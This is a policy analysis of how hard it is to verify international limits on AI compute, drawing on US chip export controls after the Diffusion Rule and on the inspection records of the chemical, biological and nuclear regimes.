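The Bureau of Industry and Security would have had to keep several running totals for each country under the rules described in its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Ordinary licensed purchases counted against the country's cap. A company authorised as a data-centre operator got its own allocation in each host country. American and allied cloud companies could get a single worldwide authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to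 keep half of theirs in the United States.

Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count toward any cap. Thirty buyers in one country who each ordered the maximum for one year would together have matched that country's three-year cap. Someone would have had to check whether the thirty were really separate companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set up a public dashboard to show how much of each country's cap it had licensed. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* dates the dashboard's last update to 15 January 2025, the day the rule formally took effect. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

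The reasons given for the repeal were mainly economic and diplomatic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls the rule "a sprawling, Biden-era regulatory disaster" that would have suffocated the AI industry and alienated allies. Complexity was also a complaint, and the Carnegie Endowment reported just before the repeal that the administration wanted a simpler framework. Soon after the rule was announced, *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, predicted that one cap for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", would be a compliance nightmare even for the Bureau. That prediction was never tested because the caps never took full effect. The episode is therefore good evidence of how much opposition a worldwide rule can attract, but weak evidence of how many sites an agency can check.

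### What replaced the Diffusion Rule

The older controls stayed in place for the next 18 months. They required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and to companies anywhere that were headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

The Bureau both tightened and loosened its controls during that time. In September 2025 it extended them to affiliates of companies on its blacklist, which added tens of thousands of parties. It suspended the extension a month later, after trade talks between Trump and Xi Jinping (Timura and Toussaint, 2026, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*). In January 2026 it also began to judge applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026).

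The real successor to the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of it. The new rule targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. An exporter now needs a licence for any chip it knows will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", sites that share work over a network. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule created the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also notes new licence terms for the United Arab Emirates.

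This is simpler than counting chips for every country, but harder to check. A chip can sit in the same rack in Malaysia for years and move in and out of compliance as the customers change. The rule puts most of the checking on companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that exporters may have to look at their customers' customers, and that if a foreign data centre cannot supply enough information, the Bureau will presume the exporter knew of a violation. Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned buyers must report every month. WilmerHale also doubts that the Bureau has the legal authority for all of this, because Congress has not passed the bill that would have extended export controls to remote access.

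If 2,400 sites worldwide hold more than 1,000 H100e and 18% of them are outside the United States and China, roughly 430 foreign data centres could supply a customer on this scale. Checking each one directly twice a year would take about 860 visits, nearly half as many as the Bureau now makes for goods of every kind.

### Too few officers, and files left open

In the year to September 2025 the Bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment. An end-use check confirms that a foreign buyer is genuine or that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Officers posted at embassies did about 88% of the checks. The Bureau had only 12 such officers in June 2025, when it asked Congress for 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Each would have made about 135 checks, or one every day and a half of work. At that pace no officer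 could spend the six inspector-days needed to check a proper sample of chips at one data centre.

By July 2026 the Bureau had 25 officers abroad and was asking for 65. Its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget he was defending would expand the unit from 299 positions to 669, a little more than double.

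The checks in China look thinnest. In the 2024 fiscal year the Bureau selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong to check after shipment, or roughly one in 10,000. That ratio covers all goods, many of them harmless, so it overstates the gap for chips. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that the Bureau could not keep up even with the checks it had selected. Of 642 checks selected over five years, 99 were still open in its system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Another 38 had been open for more than a year. For 13 checks with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list.

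Much of this failure was administrative. The case system cannot alert supervisors to overdue checks, so they have to open each record to find them. Chip registers would create far more records, and a regime that doubled its field staff without fixing its record system would mostly produce more unread inspection results.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Bureau has no long-term workforce plan and last did bureau-wide planning in 2016. In a separate audit of firearms exports, it found that staff whose job is to promote American exports carry out some of the checks. The same official might introduce a company to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

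Licensing also has a backlog, though people disagree on how bad it is. Timura and Toussaint report the longest processing times in more than 30 years. The Bureau says the roughly 30,500 applications it processed in 2025 took 62 days on average, up from 60 the year before. Both could be true, because the Bureau's average leaves out applications still waiting.

### How many chips got through

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips range from CNAS's low figure of 10,000 for 2024 alone to MIRI's high figure of 1 million. Tavenner quotes 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants a bigger budget for the Bureau, cites Justice Department cases that put the value in the billions of dollars.

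The Super Micro case accounts for a good part of that. The indictment alleges a conspiracy to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. At about $31,000 a chip, that would be at most 80,000 H100s, and fewer after accounting for the price of the other server parts.

If the 450,000 figure is right and each chip counts as about one H100e, smugglers moved only about 2% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. But those chips would add 40% to the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to China. Whether the controls worked depends a lot on which of these percentages matters, though neither is reassuring for a treaty with a ban threshold as low as MIRI's.

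### Ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which the members finished doing in 2023. The convention also covers civilian industry, because many plants that make pesticides or plastics could make ingredients for weapons.

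The OPCW can inspect around 5,000 chemical plants. Before the pandemic it inspected 241 a year, or about one visit every 20 years for the average plant. Inspectors go more often to plants that handle chemicals close to weapons ingredients, so the rest are inspected less often than that.

The convention's authors partly intended this. For the two lower-risk groups of plants, the treaty limits each state's inspections to 3 a year plus 5% of its declared sites, or to 20 if that is fewer:

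| Lower-risk plants declared | Most inspections a year | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 years |

The states with the most industry therefore have the smallest share of their sites inspected. The limit spares them a heavy burden, and they would probably not have joined without something like it. A compute treaty with the same formula would allow at most 20 visits a year to the United States, which has most of the world's large AI sites.

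Staffing is also a constraint. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that it limits staff to seven years' service, so experienced people keep leaving. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would lose inspectors to a much better-paid industry just as they became useful.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on challenge inspections, not routine visits, to find hidden weapons plants. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This is a much stronger power than the one in MIRI's draft, which requires consensus on a council that includes the likely suspects. Yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

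States probably avoid requesting challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they are reluctant to accuse a great power's ally. They may also fear having to reveal intelligence sources, or being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The delay before access may also deter them, since the host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, which gives it time to remove evidence. When Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, it asked the OPCW to help identify the substance but did not request an inspection of Russian sites. Removing the veto from MIRI's draft would be an improvement, but the chemical weapons record suggests that states might still not request inspections.

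### Biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. By spring 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, a small international staff would visit a random selection, and members could ask for an investigation of a suspected breach.

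The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that it would not make violations easier to detect, and that the visits would put commercial secrets and defence work at risk. Other members, including the European Union, had been ready to accept it, but the talks stopped and no visits took place.

The American objection about detection has a real basis. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a few people can grow a dangerous amount from a tiny sample in days, then clean the equipment. Nuclear inspectors can look for a set quantity, 8 kg of plutonium, but biology has no equivalent. Supporters of the protocol answered that visits would be worthwhile even if they didn't prove compliance, because they would make cheating more awkward and expensive.

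Inspection arrangements can fail even with only three members. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to each other's sites. Visits to some civilian sites went ahead, but the three governments never agreed on terms for military ones, and the arrangement lapsed within a few years.

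Members of the Biological Weapons Convention still exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but only about half have taken part in recent years. The support office in Geneva has had three or four staff, too few to check the reports, and it has no authority to do so. In 2022 the members set up a working group to reconsider verification, more than 20 years after the verification protocol failed.

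### Countries with almost no nuclear material

Most states have little or no nuclear material, and the IAEA saves effort by asking little of them. Since the 1970s it has offered them a small quantities protocol, an agreement that suspends most safeguards duties. The original text went too far by suspending both the state's duty to send the IAEA a first report of its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to check anything there. In 2005 the IAEA's board approved a new text that restored both.

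Switching to the new text takes only an exchange of letters, but according to the IAEA, 13 of the 99 states with such protocols still had the old text in force on 30 June 2025. The agency used to draw a yearly conclusion about states with the old text, but it has stopped because it has no right to verify anything there and so much time has passed since the board's decision.

The delay comes from governments that have not got round to the change or do not want it. The costs are trivial and most of the states pose little risk, so a shortage of inspectors or a hard technical problem does not explain it. IAEA staff hold consultations and send missions to persuade these governments, and six states changed or gave up the old text in the year to June 2025. One was Saudi Arabia, which had kept its exemption while building its first research reactor and planning nuclear power stations.

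Designers of a compute regime should worry about a case like Saudi Arabia's. A state could join with a few hundred chips, be exempted from some of the rules, and have a 100,000-chip campus three years later. If the exemption lasted until the state agreed to give it up, inspectors could be shut out of the sites that had become important. An exemption that lapsed automatically when chip imports passed a set amount would avoid this if the regime had reliable import records.

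### Iran since June 2025

Iran was one of the most closely inspected countries in the world and among the five on which the IAEA spent the most in 2019, so a lack of money or staff was not the main problem there.

Nuclear safeguards rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is, kept through visits, seals and cameras. Iran began to weaken that record in 2021, when it stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and in 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The IAEA concluded that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had built.

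Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Just before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but 17 months had passed since the bombing started.

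Iran refused inspectors access only after two states had bombed sites that were under inspection, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping to prepare the ground for the attack. A government that expected its declared data centres to become targets might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

A gap in inspections would do more lasting damage in a compute regime than in a nuclear one. Inspectors who returned to Iran could at least weigh whatever uranium they were shown and compare it with the old total, but counting chips would not reveal a training run completed while inspectors were away. In a month, 100,000 H100e could complete more than 200 runs at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could fill the gap only with records that the owner could not alter, made by devices that kept working during the dispute.

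### Sorting the causes

The cases divide fairly well by cause, though most have more than one.

| Regime | Too many sites | Too little money or staff | Refused access | No agreed test of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Yes | Main cause | Partly, in China | Partly, for rented chips |
| Chemical plant inspections | Main cause | Yes | Untested | Partly |
| Biological protocol | Partly | No | Feared, over secrets | Main cause |
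| Small quantities protocols | No | No | Main cause | No |
| Iran | No | No | Main cause | No |

The Diffusion Rule belongs in a separate category because the US government dropped it before anyone had broken it. Opposition came from the chip industry and from countries that resented their place in the ranking, and both kinds of opposition grow with the number of states and firms a rule covers. But the affiliates rule lasted only a month before the US government traded it away in talks with a single country, so two governments can also bargain away a chip agreement.

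The number of sites depends more on the size threshold than on membership. The United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so a regime limited to them would still cover about 280 of the estimated 340 sites above 10,000 H100e. Leaving out every other country would cut visits by less than a fifth. The cut would be larger at lower thresholds, since small clusters are probably spread more evenly around the world.

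Budgets and staff grow with the number of sites, but also with the number of firms, because every reseller, cloud company and tenant adds records that somebody has to reconcile. The American audit found checks stuck at that stage. A rich government can fix this if it wants to. The Bureau roughly doubled its officers abroad in a year, much faster than the IAEA has grown, though from a very small base.

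Of these causes, the need for consent grows most clearly with the number of states. Every member has to sign, pass laws, approve inspectors and update its agreement when the rules change. The last few can take a long time, as the 13 remaining old protocols show. Refusal also becomes more likely as members join. As an illustration, if each state had a 1% chance of shutting inspectors out in any year, the chance that at least one did so would be 2% with two members and 42% with 55.

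The damage from a refused inspection doesn't grow with the number of member states. If one of 55 states in a compute regime has a single modest site and refuses inspectors, the others can cut off its chips and continue. If one of two states refuses, the regime is over. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had two members, adequate money and an agreed test, because inspectors could count warheads. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without their having resumed.

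The lack of an agreed test for compliance would also make a compute regime unworkable, and the number of members hardly matters here. Neither three governments nor a group of 140 or more could agree on how to check biological sites. Compute regimes have a partial answer in the training threshold, because two rivals can write down a limit in FLOP and in principle measure it, which is a considerable advantage over biology. That advantage lasts only as long as both sides agree that the limit still tracks danger, and better algorithms will keep giving one side or the other a reason to renegotiate the limit.

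### Whether partial coverage can still deter

Supporters of inspection can reply that none of these regimes needed to catch everyone. Tax authorities audit few returns, and most people pay. A cheat who cares about money will hold back if:

chance of being caught > profit ÷ (profit + penalty)

The maximum American civil fine for an export violation is normally twice the value of the goods. For that fine to cancel out the expected profit, a smuggler who makes a 50% profit on each shipment would need to face a 20% chance of being caught, and one who makes 20% would need to face a chance of about 9%.

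One check per 10,000 exports is nowhere near that for a single shipment. Over a long scheme the odds improve:

chance of at least one check = 1 − (1 − 0.000097)^*n*

For *n* = 1,000 shipments, that is about 9%, even if officers chose at random, and in practice they choose suspicious buyers. The calculation is optimistic about enforcement because a check counts only if officers see through any dummy servers, but it is also pessimistic because tips, bank records and former employees expose many schemes without any check, and the defendants in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years in prison.

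There is little direct evidence that the controls changed behaviour. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Kessler told Congress that companies used to treat export violations as a cost of doing business. In the 2025 fiscal year the Bureau's investigations led to 65 convictions, many of them over guns, drones or aircraft parts. These numbers measure enforcement, so they can't show whether smuggling fell or agents caught more of the same amount. The better evidence is indirect. Chinese companies want far more chips than they have and smugglers can charge a premium, yet even with 450,000 smuggled chips added to Epoch AI's count, China would hold only about 8% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Large sellers such as Nvidia have too much to lose to sell to China openly, which limits China's supply more than any number of officers could.

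The chemical record is also consistent with deterrence. No inspection of an ordinary plant is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme, and the states suspected of keeping one, such as Syria, seem to have relied on military or undeclared sites. Visits every 20 years may have been enough to deter cheating at declared plants, or governments with their own secret laboratories may never have needed ordinary plants.

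The IAEA's experience is firmer evidence that an agency can deliberately inspect some places less. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its revised method, which puts the most effort into the quickest routes to a bomb, to 45 states. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, so an agency can concentrate on what matters most without growing. This works because the places the IAEA visits less often hold too little material, or the wrong kind, to make a weapon soon.

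Even under partial coverage, splitting a secret training run across many sites to hide it can make discovery more likely. Suppose a state uses 20 hidden sites, and each has a 5% chance a year of being discovered, through an informant or a customs record, for example. The chance that at least one is discovered within the year is 64%. This is a rough estimate because it treats the discoveries as independent, whereas a single defector could expose all 20 sites or good security could protect them all. A run that finished within days would also leave less time for discovery, although building the sites would take months.

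These measures work better against companies than against states. A company fears fines, prison and the loss of its supplier, while a government that has decided to cheat mostly weighs the chance of exposure against the value of the model. The capacity of unwatched sites matters a great deal when the cheater is a government. If a regime ignored every cluster below 1,000 H100e, a cluster just under that size would need about three years to reach a ban set at 10^26 FLOP, which would give informants that long to notice it. If the ban were set at 10^24 FLOP, the same cluster would need 12 days.
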